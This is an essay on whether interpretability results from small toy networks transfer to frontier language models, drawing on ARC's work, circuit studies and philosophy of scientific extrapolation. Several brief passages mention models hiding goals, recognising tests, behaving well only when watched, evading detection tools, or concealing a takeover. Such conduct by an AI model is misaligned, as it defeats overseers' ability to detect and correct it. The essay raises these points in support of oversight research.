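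Heads that look different may also perform the same function. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models on a task that requires copying part of a sequence, varying only how common the tokens were. Rare and common tokens produced circuits with different connections, which would normally suggest different mechanisms. But even repeating the same search gave different circuits, and connections found with one kind of token also worked for the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections that most of the circuits shared were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

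Makou and colleagues checked that their tests could detect a real difference by training small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and the tests distinguished the two rules. The researchers compared circuits only within each model, so they did not show that the mismatched heads in separately trained models perform the same function. Still, their result is a good reason not to infer from different parts that the mechanism is different.

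All these models are much smaller than frontier models. The table compares the range of model sizes in each study with the gap between its largest model and Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has three trillion parameters.

| Study | Sizes | Largest is bigger than smallest by a factor of | Kimi K3.1 Pro is bigger than largest by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bali and colleagues | 7 to 124 million | 18 | 24,000 |
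| Trott | 14 to 410 million | 29 | 7,300 |
| Makou and colleagues | 70 million to 1.4 billion | 20 | 2,100 |
| Tigges and colleagues, circuits | 70 million to 2.8 billion | 40 | 1,100 |
| Tigges and colleagues, performance only | 70 million to 12 billion | 170 | 250 |

In every row, the extrapolation is longer than the series that supports it. The training also differs, because the Pythia models learned only to predict text, while frontier models go through a great deal of further training. *Universality of LLM mechanisms across scale and diversity*, an abstract for a talk in March 2026, covers somewhat larger models than most of these. It reports that versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter model that differed in their starting point, the order of their data or the choice of data became more similar as training went on. However, the abstract describes a comparison of the models' outputs, and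 different mechanisms can produce similar outputs.

### Mechanisms that appear only at scale

A sceptic can accept all this and still object that large models have mechanisms that no small model has. Even within Pythia, the 70-million-parameter model never learns the task with John and Mary, so someone who studied only that model would have found no circuit for it. Chughtai and colleagues also cite evidence that models can gain particular abilities abruptly as they grow, while their overall error falls smoothly.

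The objection is correct, but toy results can still support some claims about large models. Finding a mechanism in small models is a reason to expect it in large ones, but failing to find it is hardly a reason to expect large models to lack it, because the small models may be unable to do the task. A researcher can therefore use toy results to argue that a frontier model contains a certain mechanism, but not that it contains nothing else. This matters for safety because a frontier model might also have a hidden goal or the ability to recognise a test.

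New abilities may also build on old mechanisms. Trott suggests that induction heads, which continue sequences that have appeared before, may sometimes respond to abstract resemblances as well as exact repetition. If so, knowing how the simple mechanism works would help researchers recognise its more sophisticated form.

The worry that large models replace simple mechanisms with better ones is harder to answer. Comparing models of different sizes reveals a replacement only if it happens within the range studied. The tasks in these studies were also easy enough for small models, so there was little pressure on larger models to develop a new method. Tigges and colleagues think it very possible that harder tasks, which allow a wider range of solutions, would show different trends.

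Larger models might resemble one another more while resembling toys less. In Trott's data, the schedules of different-sized models agreed more closely when the models were larger. This fits the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which predicts that models' internal representations converge as they grow and learn from more data. If that trend continues up to the frontier, a finding from one frontier model should transfer well to another, but the convergence would not help a researcher who starts with a toy.

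## The view that small models must be understood first

Some researchers want methods that could fully explain any trained network. Such a method ought to work on a very small network, so they use toy models as a first test. They care less whether a toy model resembles a frontier model.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on alignment theory, made the case for this test in January 2026. The networks in ARC's *AlgZoo* have between 8 and 1,408 parameters, and each learned a simple algorithmic task. The largest one that ARC thinks it more or less understands has 32 parameters. The next one it worked hard on has 432, and ARC failed to understand it. ARC thinks ambitious researchers have put too much effort into partly understanding extremely complex models and too little into fully understanding slightly complex ones. It argues that explaining a model with a few hundred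 parameters probably has to become easy before anyone can explain one with billions.

### What ARC counts as an explanation

ARC's standard for understanding a network is so demanding that researchers can fail to meet it even when the parameters fit on one page. It requires a mechanistic estimate, which is an estimate of the model's performance derived from its parameters, without generalising from examples of its behaviour. The usual alternative is sampling, in which researchers run the model on many random inputs and count the right answers. Sampling works well, but it doesn't explain the result, and it assumes that untested inputs are like the tested ones. Mike Winer of ARC explains "mechanistic" as never making that assumption, even about a single neuron.

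The assumption is dangerous if a model behaves well whenever it might be under test. An estimate from the parameters could in principle show that the model would do something terrible in one case in a billion, even if no such case came up in testing.

Mechanistic estimates can also be very bad. If a model chooses among ten positions, someone could guess that its accuracy is 10% without looking at its parameters. ARC therefore judges an estimate in two ways. One is whether it comes as close to the true accuracy as sampling does with the same amount of computation.

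The stricter test is surprise accounting, which adds up all the coincidences that an explanation takes for granted. ARC measures these in bits, so a fact that could equally well have gone either way counts as one bit, and a coincidence with a 1 in 2,048 chance counts as eleven. The total also includes any surprise about the model's accuracy that remains after the explanation. Training selects one set of parameters from a huge number of possible ones, and the strictness of that selection can also be measured in bits. ARC says it fully understands a model when the explanation's total is no larger than training's. A larger total means the explanation contains more coincidence than training can account for, so it must have missed something.

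### A network with ten parameters

ARC's smallest worked example is a recurrent network, which processes its input one item at a time and updates a memory after each. It receives two numbers and has to pick the position of the second-largest, which in this case is the smaller one. Its memory consists of two neurons. At each step, each neuron takes a weighted sum of the new number and both neurons' old values, and replaces the result with zero if it is negative.

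ARC also built a perfect version by hand, which is easier to follow than the trained one. Call the numbers *a* and *b*. After the network has read both, the first neuron holds *b* − *a* and the second holds *a* − *b*, with any negative value replaced by zero. If the numbers are 5 and then 3, the neurons hold 0 and 2. The score for the first position is the first neuron minus the second, or −2, and the score for the second position is the reverse, or 2. The network therefore picks the second position, where the 3 is.

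Training produced nearly the same solution with less tidy weights. ARC divided all possible pairs of numbers into six regions to work out how often the trained network is wrong. Within each region, the difference between the two scores is *pa* − *qb*, where *p* and *q* are positive constants. The network is always right in four of the regions. The other two contain the pairs in which *a* and *b* are equal or nearly equal, and there the network is always right only if *p* equals *q*. In the trained network, *p* and *q* differ by about 1 part in 2,048.

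The error rate then follows from geometry. On a graph of *a* against *b*, the network should switch its answer along the line *a* = *b*. It switches instead along a line tilted about 1/4,096 of a radian from that one, and it is wrong only for pairs between the two lines. The lines cross at the origin, so they form two thin wedges that together span about 1/2,048 of a radian. ARC draws *a* and *b* from normal distributions that make every direction from the origin equally likely. Dividing 1/2,048 by the 2π radians in a full circle therefore gives an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Estimating the rate this precisely by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

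The explanation costs about 40 bits:

| What ARC had to check | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of all 10 parameters, and whether each of 4 is larger than 1 in size | 14 |
| Which constant is larger in each of 4 regions | 4 |
| That the constants nearly match in the other 2 regions, at 11 bits each | 22 |

Training probably had to make those constants nearly equal, so it plausibly did about 40 bits of selection. ARC is fairly comfortable calling this a full understanding. It would not say the same of this method applied to a much deeper network, because the method checks regions one at a time and the number of regions grows exponentially with depth.

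### The 432-parameter network

The 32-parameter network does the same task with three numbers and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC used approximate symmetries in the network's weights to avoid checking every region separately, and the resulting estimate was roughly as efficient as sampling. The 432-parameter network has sixteen neurons, does the task with ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. It has too many regions even for that approach.

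ARC worked out what five of the sixteen neurons do. One roughly stores the largest number before the latest, and another stores how far the latest number exceeds it. The other three compare the latest number with the largest so far, in two cases after leaving out one recent number. Leaving out a number is useful because it lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest. ARC extended the idea into a hand-built network with 22 neurons that is 99% accurate, which is better than the trained network. It still cannot explain the trained network, because most of the other eleven neurons are densely connected and small errors in the approximate descriptions add up.

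Sampling is also hard to beat on a network this small. Running a thousand random sequences takes roughly three million multiplications and gives the accuracy to within about 0.7 percentage points. ARC has challenged other researchers to find a mechanistic method that does as well, and says success would be a major breakthrough.

Readers made some progress in the comments on *AlgZoo*. One described four neurons with a simple formula based on the largest number so far, the second-largest, and how long ago the largest appeared. The formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in those neurons, but the reader only partly understood how the weights produce this pattern and had not looked at most of the other neurons. Martin Keane found that the network seems to encode its answer in two ways, depending on whether the largest number comes before or after the second-largest. Another commenter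 asked whether Keane could turn this into an estimate of accuracy, which would mean deducing the patterns from the weights instead of observing them. Keane replied with a more exact description of the calculation, but was not sure it was what ARC had asked for.

Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, returned to run it in August 2026. In the discussion under his announcement, *Returning to ARC*, a reply on ARC's behalf conceded that ARC could not yet succeed even with the simplest networks and that explaining the AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone. One reader claimed in response to have done this. The work is in a private repository, and an AI model wrote the summary. The summary gives the 432-parameter network's accuracy as 0.953019, exactly the figure from sampling. That match is suspicious because sampling involves random error. Two independent figures would normally agree to six decimal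 places only if someone had sampled over a hundred billion sequences, so both may come from the same samples.

### Starting before training

ARC has had more success with untrained networks. Every network starts with random weights, so a method for random networks could be a first step towards one that updates its explanation during training. In May 2026, ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* described a way to estimate such a network's average output without running it. The method starts with the probability distribution of the inputs and approximates how each layer changes it. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling while using less than a hundredth of the arithmetic.

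These networks have about 330,000 parameters each, so ARC can make good estimates for a random network more than 700 times as large as the trained one it failed on. This suggests that most of the difficulty comes from what training adds, and that parameter count is a poor guide to which models will be easy. Roughly, ARC's method first treats activations as if they followed a bell curve, then tracks the simplest departures from it. In a trained network, more complicated departures can matter a great deal, and the method would need a way to identify those that do.

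*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), the paper behind the result, conjectures that a mechanistic method can match any other way of estimating if it can use the history of the network's training. The reasoning is that choosing what to check should never be worse than checking blindly. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes some progress on trained two-layer networks. But when ARC announced a contest in June to improve its estimates for random networks, it acknowledged that the method breaks down as networks get deeper and that even tiny trained networks remain hard.

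ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial case of learned structure, and Winer similarly writes that continued failure on simple examples "will be a huge red flag". Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers unnecessary. He gives less than even odds to the riskier of ARC's two main bets, that explaining what a network has learned is not much harder than training the network was. He also thinks that if ARC is going to fail, there is a good chance it will know within six to twelve months.

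### Methods that cannot scale

Leo Gao makes a different case for small models in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI but was giving a personal opinion, thinks a method can be critical to understanding frontier models even if nobody could ever run it on one. Researchers who rigorously understand small models might notice recurring patterns, then use them to design methods that use less compute. Gao thinks researchers would learn a lot from an interpretable GPT-1 about how to make an interpretable GPT-2. One commenter wants to start with even smaller models, fully understanding one-layer models before moving on to two layers and then four.

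ARC's argument requires only a method that works on large networks as well as small ones. Gao's argument also requires at least some of the patterns in small models to recur in larger ones, which is a form of universality.

Gao's main example is OpenAI's work on weight-sparse transformers. In 2022, researchers found the circuit that GPT-2 Small uses for sentences like the one about John and Mary. It contained more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels, and it left the MLPs unexplained. Gao and colleagues trained new transformers in which only a small fraction of the weights are nonzero, so that each part connects to few others. They then pruned each model to find the smallest set of parts that could still do a particular task. For tasks that Gao considers about as complex as the earlier one, half a dozen channels and neurons were enough. A person can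 often fully understand such a circuit in a day.

The OpenAI team checked a circuit by fixing everything outside it at its average activation over the training data, and the circuit still did the task. Gao acknowledges that the comparison with GPT-2 Small is not quite fair, because simple circuits are easier to find in a model built to have them. Gao guesses that researchers could extend the technique to existing models.

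A researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program repeated this work in 2026 and confirmed much of it. On two of three tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than an ordinary model that did equally well, and the circuits looked interpretable. But the researcher also found signs that these circuits were not faithful.

One test of pruning used a nonsense task. The original task, following a name with the right pronoun, "he" or "she", took a circuit of about 10 parts. The researcher replaced the pronouns with "is" for men's names and "when" for women's. The model had no reason to have learned this rule, but pruning still produced a circuit of about 30 parts that followed it more than 95% of the time, so pruning can create a circuit for something the model doesn't do.

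Another test used sentences such as "When Leo was at the store, Mia urged him". The correct pronoun refers to the first person, but the two people had opposite genders in every sentence used for pruning. A circuit could also get the answer by choosing the opposite of the second person's gender. When both people had the same gender, the full model still got 81% right, so it must have been using the first name. Many of the pruned circuits got almost none right, which means they had done well on the original sentences by a method that the full model did not rely on.

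Unlike OpenAI, the researcher set parts outside the circuit to zero instead of their average. This gave smaller circuits, but the researcher later thought that averages might have given more faithful ones. The results show that this way of pruning sparse models can mislead, not that training them is a mistake. A commenter who works on splitting models' parameters into simple pieces had seen similar problems. When researchers remove many parts at once, they can choose parts whose removal has effects that cancel out. The commenter's solution is to remove different combinations of parts, chosen either at random or to break the explanation, and check whether the circuit still works.

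This weakens the claim that researchers fully understand these circuits, but it supports working on small models. One person could retrain the models, prune one of them 100 times and find the problem. In a frontier model, a neat but unfaithful circuit might have gone unchallenged for much longer.

### What failure and success show

A method that cannot explain a 432-parameter network is unlikely to explain a model with trillions of parameters, but a method that succeeds on the small network may still fail on the larger model. Failure on a small model therefore seems to count against a method more than success counts in its favour.

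Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95% of the methods that can explain a large language model can also explain the small network, as can half of the methods that fail on the large model. If a method starts with a 10% chance of working on the large model, passing the test on the small network raises that chance to about 17%, while failing lowers it to about 1%.

The history of interpretability gives some reason to discount success on small models. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, methods that had worked on artificially simple AIs failed on real language models, and by 2024–2025 researchers were confused again. An explanation of one small network may not even apply to another that does the same task. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) examined 30 small recurrent networks that track, with 100% accuracy, whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones.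 By the paper's measure, the smallest group of neurons that carried the answer had two neurons in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

But the asymmetry depends on the test. It is large when methods that will never scale can pass easily, as checking regions one by one did on the ten-parameter network. If only 5% of methods that will never scale could explain the 432-parameter network, then in the same example passing would raise a method's chance from 10% to 68%. ARC's challenge may be a test of this kind, since people have worked hard on it and nobody has convincingly passed. Failure is also evidence only against the methods that people have tried, and a better one might succeed.

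### Reasons to skip the small models

The 95% in that example assumes that small networks are easier to explain than large ones, which may be wrong. A network with sixteen neurons has too few to use a separate neuron for each job. Keane found that removing almost any neuron from the 432-parameter network badly damaged its accuracy. ARC's 22-neuron network is more accurate and easier to understand, although nobody knows whether training would find such a solution if given enough neurons. If only 60% of the methods that work on large models would work on the 432-parameter network, failing the test would lower a method's chance of working on large models from 10% to just 8%.

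ARC's partial answer is that language models can easily do the tasks in AlgZoo, so understanding these networks is practically a prerequisite for fully understanding language models. That doesn't quite follow, because a language model may find the second-largest number in a quite different way, such as by writing out the comparisons. But the argument does work against anyone whose method is meant to explain every network, because that method should also explain unusually cramped ones.

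A researcher could also study something between a tiny network and a frontier model. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) partly reverse-engineers a recurrent network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets. The network plans its moves, but its goals and actions are much easier to observe than a language model's. Someone suggested chess programs to ARC as a similar halfway point. ARC replied that explaining one would probably be just as hard as explaining a language model, apart from some problems with unknown inputs.

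Others doubt that anyone needs full understanding. A tool that catches most deception would be valuable even if nobody could explain the rest of the model, which is roughly why Google DeepMind prefers to measure progress on proxy tasks. ARC accepts that partial success could be useful, especially for estimating the chance of rare events. But developers who rely on partial understanding will be tempted to train models against whatever their tools detect. One commenter on Gao's essay argues that this encourages models to hide what the tools look for, and that a deeper understanding might be harder to evade and would help developers fix the cause.

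The most fundamental objection is that full human understanding may be impossible. Another commenter on the essay argues that the world is extremely detailed and that AI systems absorb much of this detail, so no person could hold it all in mind. Taking one question at a time doesn't help much, because a perfect answer to even one question has to rule out hidden structure elsewhere in the model that would change the answer. The commenter used to be more optimistic about finding answers that are well supported but unproven. Self-repair, in which other parts of a model compensate when researchers remove one, was one thing that made this harder in practice. The commenter still likes most of the research that Gao describes, and mainly objects to setting a goal that is probably impossible.

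This objection is stronger against Gao than against ARC, which doesn't require a person to understand the explanation. ARC's explanation of a chess program would predict how often it wins from a given position, with less computation than playing the games. The predicted win rate would drop in positions where the program was not trying to win. But the explanation would be a huge mathematical object and would not teach anyone the rules of chess. ARC hopes to ask similar questions about dangerous behaviour, such as how likely investigators would be to find something badly wrong if they looked into an incident. ARC concedes that this would miss a takeover hidden so well that investigators would find nothing.

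## When a result in one system supports a claim about another

Biologists who experiment on rats, physicists who build imitation black holes, and researchers who work with toy models all examine one system closely to learn about another. Philosophers of science have argued for decades about when results from one system count as evidence about the other, and much of what they say applies to neural networks.

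### Rats, mice and people

LaFollette and Shanks (1995), in *Two Models of Models in Biomedical Research*, distinguish two ways of using laboratory animals. Researchers can use animals to generate hypotheses about people, which they then have to test in people. They can also treat an animal as a causal model and infer the cause of a human disease from its cause in the animal. LaFollette and Shanks think animals are good for the first purpose and probably not for the second. Their distinction has been influential, though *Evaluating animal models* calls it flawed and proposes a classification closer to scientific practice.

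One of their examples is phenol, a chemical that the body has to alter before excreting it easily. Pigs alter about 95% of it by attaching glucuronic acid, but humans alter only 12% that way and 80% by attaching sulphate. Rats are closer to humans, altering 45% with sulphate. All three species get rid of phenol, so knowing that two systems do the same job is weak evidence that they do it in the same way.

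LaFollette and Shanks hold that an animal works as a causal model only if it has no causally relevant differences from humans. Having most of the same parts isn't enough, because the shared parts may depend on the ones that differ. But researchers can only rule out relevant differences by also studying the disease in humans, and by then they probably know most of what they wanted to learn from the animal. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle.

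The simplest way to justify extrapolating from one system to another is to assume that they are alike until someone finds a difference. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of Steel's 2008 book *Across the Boundaries*, Trott points out that this rule makes extrapolation easiest to justify when researchers know least about the systems, because they then know of no differences.

Steel's solution is comparative process tracing. Researchers work out the whole chain of causes in the animal, then compare it with the human chain only at stages where a difference is likely and would affect the outcome. A late stage that every effect on the outcome must pass through is especially useful to compare, because earlier differences matter only if they change that stage. Researchers can therefore leave the earlier stages unexamined.

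Steel illustrates this with aflatoxin, a poison from mould that causes liver cancer in rats but apparently not in mice. People who had eaten it also had more liver cancer, but many had hepatitis B, which causes the same cancer, and nobody could ethically feed aflatoxin to people. Researchers instead compared the stages by which it acts in each species. Rats, mice and humans all begin by converting aflatoxin into the same substance, which mice then neutralise much more effectively than rats or humans do. In rats the substance attaches to DNA and causes a particular mutation, which researchers also found in human cells in the laboratory. They concluded, without following the whole process in a living person, that rats were a better guide to humans than mice were.

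Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013), in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*, argue that Steel has not escaped the extrapolator's circle. Every comparison needed human data, and in their view those data made the rats redundant. They also object that some of the human data came from blood samples and not from patients' outcomes. This second objection weakens the first, because if the human data did not cover cancer itself, researchers still needed the rats to connect the mutation with tumours.

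Howick and colleagues are more convincing when they ask how anyone can know that every effect passes through the chosen stage. Doctors once expected drugs that suppress extra heartbeats to prevent sudden deaths. But in a trial of 1,827 heart attack survivors, 4.5% of those taking either of two such drugs died of cardiac arrest or an irregular heartbeat, compared with 1.2% of those taking a placebo. The drugs had set off a mechanism that nobody suspected. Similarly, a language model could have a second route to an answer, and a researcher who checked only one stage of the first route would miss it.

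The aflatoxin researchers also had the advantage that people had already eaten the poison and developed cancer. Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, contrasts this with predicting the effect of something that has not yet happened in the target. Suppose free bed nets reduced malaria in one region, and a government wants to know whether they would in another. Some people use such nets for fishing. If nobody has handed out nets in the second region, statistics from there cannot show what people would do with them. Khosrowi suggests testing parts of the process, such as whether the nets' insecticide kills local mosquitoes, and asking people how they would use a net.

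Interpretability researchers face both situations. A claim about how an existing language model adds is like the aflatoxin case, but easier to test, because anyone with the model's files can experiment on it. To test whether the model adds the way the toy network does, researchers could start by checking whether it represents numbers as positions on circles, without tracing the rest of the calculation. The question of whether a future model will hide its goals is more like the one about bed nets, except that nobody can test the parts of a model that doesn't exist yet.

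Another defence of animal experiments is that they have a good record. The philosopher Ronald Giere wrote that all of the roughly 30 chemicals known to cause cancer in people also cause it in rats at high doses. LaFollette and Shanks reply that in one test, 19 of 20 chemicals that probably don't cause cancer in people caused it in rats. If both figures held generally, a positive result in rats would have a Bayes factor of 1 divided by 0.95, or about 1.05. It would be almost worthless as evidence, even though every human carcinogen also caused cancer in rats. The record of toy models should therefore include both their successes and the mechanisms that appeared in them but not in language models.

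### Imitation black holes

In 1975 Stephen Hawking calculated that black holes should give off radiation. It would be far too faint for astronomers to detect, so in 1981 William Unruh proposed studying a substitute, a fluid that flows faster than sound travels through it. Sound cannot escape upstream in such a fluid, much as light cannot escape from a black hole. The equations for the two cases have the same form, and they predict that the fluid will emit sound waves equivalent to Hawking's radiation. In 2016 Jeff Steinhauer reported detecting this effect in a Bose-Einstein condensate, an extremely cold gas that behaves like a fluid.

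Dardashti, Hartmann and colleagues (2016), in *Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments*, ask whether an analogue experiment in a fluid makes it more probable that real black holes radiate. They think matching equations are not enough, because the equations rest on different assumptions about gravity and about fluids. If those assumptions are unrelated, a result in the fluid does not change the probability that black holes radiate.

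But the two calculations share a weakness. Hawking's includes wavelengths so short that the theory behind it may no longer hold. The calculation for fluids includes wavelengths shorter than the distance between molecules, where a fluid can't be treated as continuous. Both may still be right if what happens at these scales generally has no significant effect on the radiation. A successful experiment with a fluid makes this shared assumption more probable, which makes radiation from black holes more probable too. Dardashti and colleagues prove that this follows whenever the assumption is uncertain and its truth would make both theories more likely to hold.

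Crowther, Linnemann and Wüthrich (2018), in *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments*, object that this reasoning begs the question. Experiments on fluids can show that anything the theory describes correctly will radiate, but they can't show that the theory describes black holes correctly, which is the point in doubt. In their view, even a probabilistic link between black holes and the shared assumption takes for granted part of what the experiment was supposed to establish. They find it absurd that laboratory work could make physicists ever more certain about black holes without anyone observing one.

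They compare the situation to a dispute about consciousness. Some philosophers think that anything organised in the right way is conscious, perhaps even the population of China considered as a single system. Others disagree, and observing thousands of conscious people will not persuade them that the population as a whole is conscious, because they never doubted that individual people were.

Crowther and colleagues are right that the experiments cannot establish the link between the fluids and black holes. But supposing that a link may exist is much weaker than supposing that black holes radiate, and anyone who gives it some chance should let the result count a little. They accept that confidence should increase, perhaps only slightly, once someone grants the link, so the disagreement is largely about how probable the link is. Their caution is reasonable because the main theoretical argument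 for the link assumes a violation of relativity at tiny scales that other experiments have made unlikely. *What is so special about analogue simulations?* (2022) also finds the support for the link weak, but leaves open whether the fluids provide some ordinary confirmation by analogy.

Their objection also applies only to targets that nobody can experiment on. They assume that a model can be evidence when researchers can compare it with its target. According to *How to engineer a quantum wavefunction* (2021), a full comparison requires experiments on both kinds of system in the same setting. Researchers can run such experiments on a toy model and an existing language model, so the charge of circularity is much weaker there than for black holes or for AI systems that nobody has built.

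### An illustrative calculation

Some invented numbers show how much depends on the link between the two systems. Suppose someone claims that a language model uses a certain mechanism, and researchers then find the mechanism in a toy model. Let *s* be the probability that the two models share whatever causes the mechanism to develop, and assume *s* is the same whether or not the claim is true.

If the two share the cause, the toy shows the mechanism with probability 0.95 when the language model has it and 0.05 when it doesn't. If they do not share the cause, the toy is irrelevant and shows the mechanism half the time in either case. The Bayes factor is then

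[0.95*s* + 0.5(1 − *s*)] / [0.05*s* + 0.5(1 − *s*)].

| Probability of a shared cause, *s* | Bayes factor | A claim that starts at 30% rises to |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 30% (no change) |
| 0.2 | 1.4 | 38% |
| 0.8 | 6.1 | 72% |

Now suppose researchers test the language model directly, with a method that gives a positive result 80% of the time if the claim is true and 30% of the time if it is false. Direct tests are sometimes wrong, as the pruned circuits that followed a nonsense rule showed. A positive result from this test has a Bayes factor of 2.7, so it would raise the probability of the claim from 30% to 53%. The toy result is equally strong evidence when *s* is about 0.51, and stronger evidence than the direct test when *s* is higher.

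Nobody knows what *s* is for a frontier model. Comparisons between language models of different sizes give some evidence, but only for models far smaller than those at the frontier. A sceptic who puts *s* at 0.2 and an enthusiast who puts it at 0.8 can agree about everything that happened in the toy model and still disagree about whether the claim is now likely.

The calculation also suggests why the extrapolator's circle is less of a problem than it sounds. Researchers don't need to be sure that the language model shares the toy's cause, which would require knowing the language model thoroughly. Suppose *s* is 0.2, and they check one stage in the language model. The check succeeds 90% of the time if the two systems share the cause and 30% of the time if they do not, whether or not the claim is true. If it succeeds, *s* rises to 0.43, and the toy result now raises the probability of the claim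 from 30% to 49%, instead of to 38%. Steel's method works in roughly this way. In practice, the check would often be direct evidence for the claim as well.

The Bayes factor depends heavily on the assumption that an irrelevant toy would show the mechanism half the time. At *s* = 0.2, the factor is 3 if an irrelevant toy would show the mechanism only 10% of the time, but about 1.2 if it would do so 90% of the time. A surprising result in a toy is therefore stronger evidence than an expected one. Dardashti and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about black holes, arguing that physicists would learn more from an experiment with superfluid helium-3 than from one with a Bose-Einstein condensate, because they are less sure of the physics of helium-3.

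The formula gives a negative result as much weight against a claim as it gives a positive result in its favor, which is too much when the toy model is too small for the task.

### More probable or merely thinkable

People who say that toy models can only suggest hypotheses usually mean that they suggest good ones. A scientist might also have a useful idea while jogging, so LaFollette and Shanks have to explain why animal experiments are a scientific source of hypotheses and jogging is not. They answer that animals' organs do similar things to people's, so ideas from animal experiments will probably be fruitful. But if these ideas are fruitful partly because they are true more often than ideas from jogging, then the animal experiments are evidence for them.

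Researchers can imagine many mechanisms that a language model might use. If they test one because it appeared in a toy model, they presumably think its appearance there makes it more likely to be in the language model. They are then treating the toy result as evidence, with a Bayes factor above 1, even if they call it inspiration. They might also choose the mechanism because it would be easy to test, or important if the language model used it, but those reasons would apply equally to one that someone had made up.

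A toy model can also suggest an idea that nobody had considered. There is then no earlier probability to raise, and people have to judge the idea partly on other grounds, much as chemists judged Kekulé's ring structure for benzene. The toy model can still provide evidence for the idea it suggested. Once somebody has described the mechanism, we can ask how probable it would have seemed without the toy model, and whether the toy model changes that probability.

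The philosopher Paul Bartha takes a stricter view of analogies. As Dardashti and colleagues explain it, he thinks an analogy can make a hypothesis plausible enough to take seriously but cannot confirm it, because researchers already know about the similarities, and pointing them out again adds no evidence. Even if this argument holds for analogies in general, it doesn't apply to a new experiment such as the one on modular addition, because nobody knew what the network would learn until it was trained and examined.

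A toy result can be evidence for a claim without being strong enough to act on. At *s* = 0.2, the claim in the example is still more likely to be false than true, and a developer who relied on it for safety would be reckless. With a factor of 1.4, the sensible response is usually to do another experiment.

### How something could happen

Researchers build some toy models to reproduce a phenomenon they have already seen in large models. If the toy model succeeds, it provides what philosophers call a how-possibly explanation, an account of how something could come about, which may not be how it does. For example, birds use air sacs to move air through their lungs in one direction, while mammals use a diaphragm to draw air in and push it out. Both oxygenate the blood. A working copy of a bird's lung would show one way an animal could breathe, but not how people do.

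A toy model is weak evidence about a large model if its builders kept adjusting it until it worked. They were likely to succeed whether or not the large model works the same way, so their success barely changes the odds that it does (the Bayes factor is close to 1).

ARC's hand-built network with 22 neurons shows one way to find the second-largest number, but it is hardly evidence that training would produce the same design. The addition network is better evidence of what training produces, because it could have learned a method without circles.

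The toy model of superposition is partly a how-possibly explanation. Researchers had already seen neurons in larger networks that respond to unrelated things. The toy model shows how superposition could produce such neurons, but other processes might produce them too.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, require a faithful explanation to match a model's intermediate activations at each layer as well as its outputs. A toy model that reproduces only a large model's outputs meets the easier of these two requirements. Researchers have to examine the large model's activations to learn whether it takes the same steps as the toy.

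How-possibly explanations are still useful. If someone argues that no transformer could learn a certain procedure, one small transformer that learns it refutes the claim. It can also make people take seriously an explanation they had dismissed as impossible. Crowther and colleagues accept that imitation black holes can serve as a "proof of concept" in this way. A toy model can do more if it also behaves in a way its builders did not plan, because researchers can then look for the same behaviour in the large model, where it might easily be absent.

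### Many toys with the same weakness

Many weak results could together provide strong evidence if each toy's relevance to the language model were a separate question. For example, if ten toys all showed the mechanism and *s* were 0.2 for each, their Bayes factors would multiply to about 38, and the claim's probability would rise from 30% to 94%.

But the toys may all be relevant or all irrelevant for the same reason. Perhaps they all learned the mechanism because they had too few neurons for anything else. In that case, a single irrelevant toy is still just as likely to show the mechanism, but if one does, the other nine will too. Adding more toys then only removes the small chance that a relevant toy gave the wrong result. The combined Bayes factor can't exceed (1 + *s*)/(1 − *s*), which is 1.5 when *s* is 0.2. The first toy raises the probability of the claim to 38%, and any number of others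 can raise it only to 39%.

Dardashti and colleagues find a ceiling of a similar kind for imitation black holes. Let *x* be the initial probability that tiny-scale details make no significant difference to the radiation. The most that experiments on fluids can do is make this certain. The probability that the theory holds for black holes then rises by

(1 − *x*)(*m*₁ − *m*₀),

where *m*₁ is the probability that the theory holds if the details make no difference, and *m*₀ is the probability that it holds if they do. If *x* is 0.6, *m*₁ is 0.9 and *m*₀ is 0.1, the probability starts at 58% and can never pass 90%. In the examples that Dardashti and colleagues plot, three or four successful experiments are enough to get close to the ceiling when *x* is above one half. This also answers part of Crowther and colleagues' worry about ever-growing certainty, as they acknowledge that the gain generally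 has a limit.

The easiest way to get more results is to retrain the same toy model from new starting points, as Chughtai and colleagues did 50 times with their five-card network. But all 50 networks were small and had only one task, so comparing them could not show whether either their size or the single task was responsible for their similarities.

Toy models that differ in the respect that raises doubt, such as larger networks or networks with several tasks, are much more informative. If the mechanism still appears after such a change, one reason to think the toy models irrelevant is weaker, and *s* should rise.

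Researchers can also test the language model directly. After a single toy model with *s* = 0.2, one positive result from the fallible direct test would raise the probability of the claim to 62%, assuming that the test's errors are independent of the toy model's. Adding more toy models with the same weakness could not raise it above 39%.

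## Superposition: a toy result followed into language models

Superposition is probably the toy result that researchers have followed furthest into language models. Some of its predictions held up there and others failed, so it can help show which parts of a toy result carry over.

### How the toy model works

The network that Elhage and colleagues trained in 2022 compresses a list of feature strengths into fewer numbers and then tries to recover it:

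x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here x is the original list and x′ is the network's reconstruction. The matrix W gives each feature a direction in the smaller space, and Wx is the sum of the directions of the features that are present, each multiplied by its strength. Multiplying by Wᵀ measures how far this sum lies along each feature's direction. The bias b shifts each result by a fixed amount, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero.

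If two features have directions at right angles, neither affects the other's reading. Otherwise, each shows up faintly when only the other is present, an effect called interference. The matrix WᵀW shows how much each feature interferes with every other.

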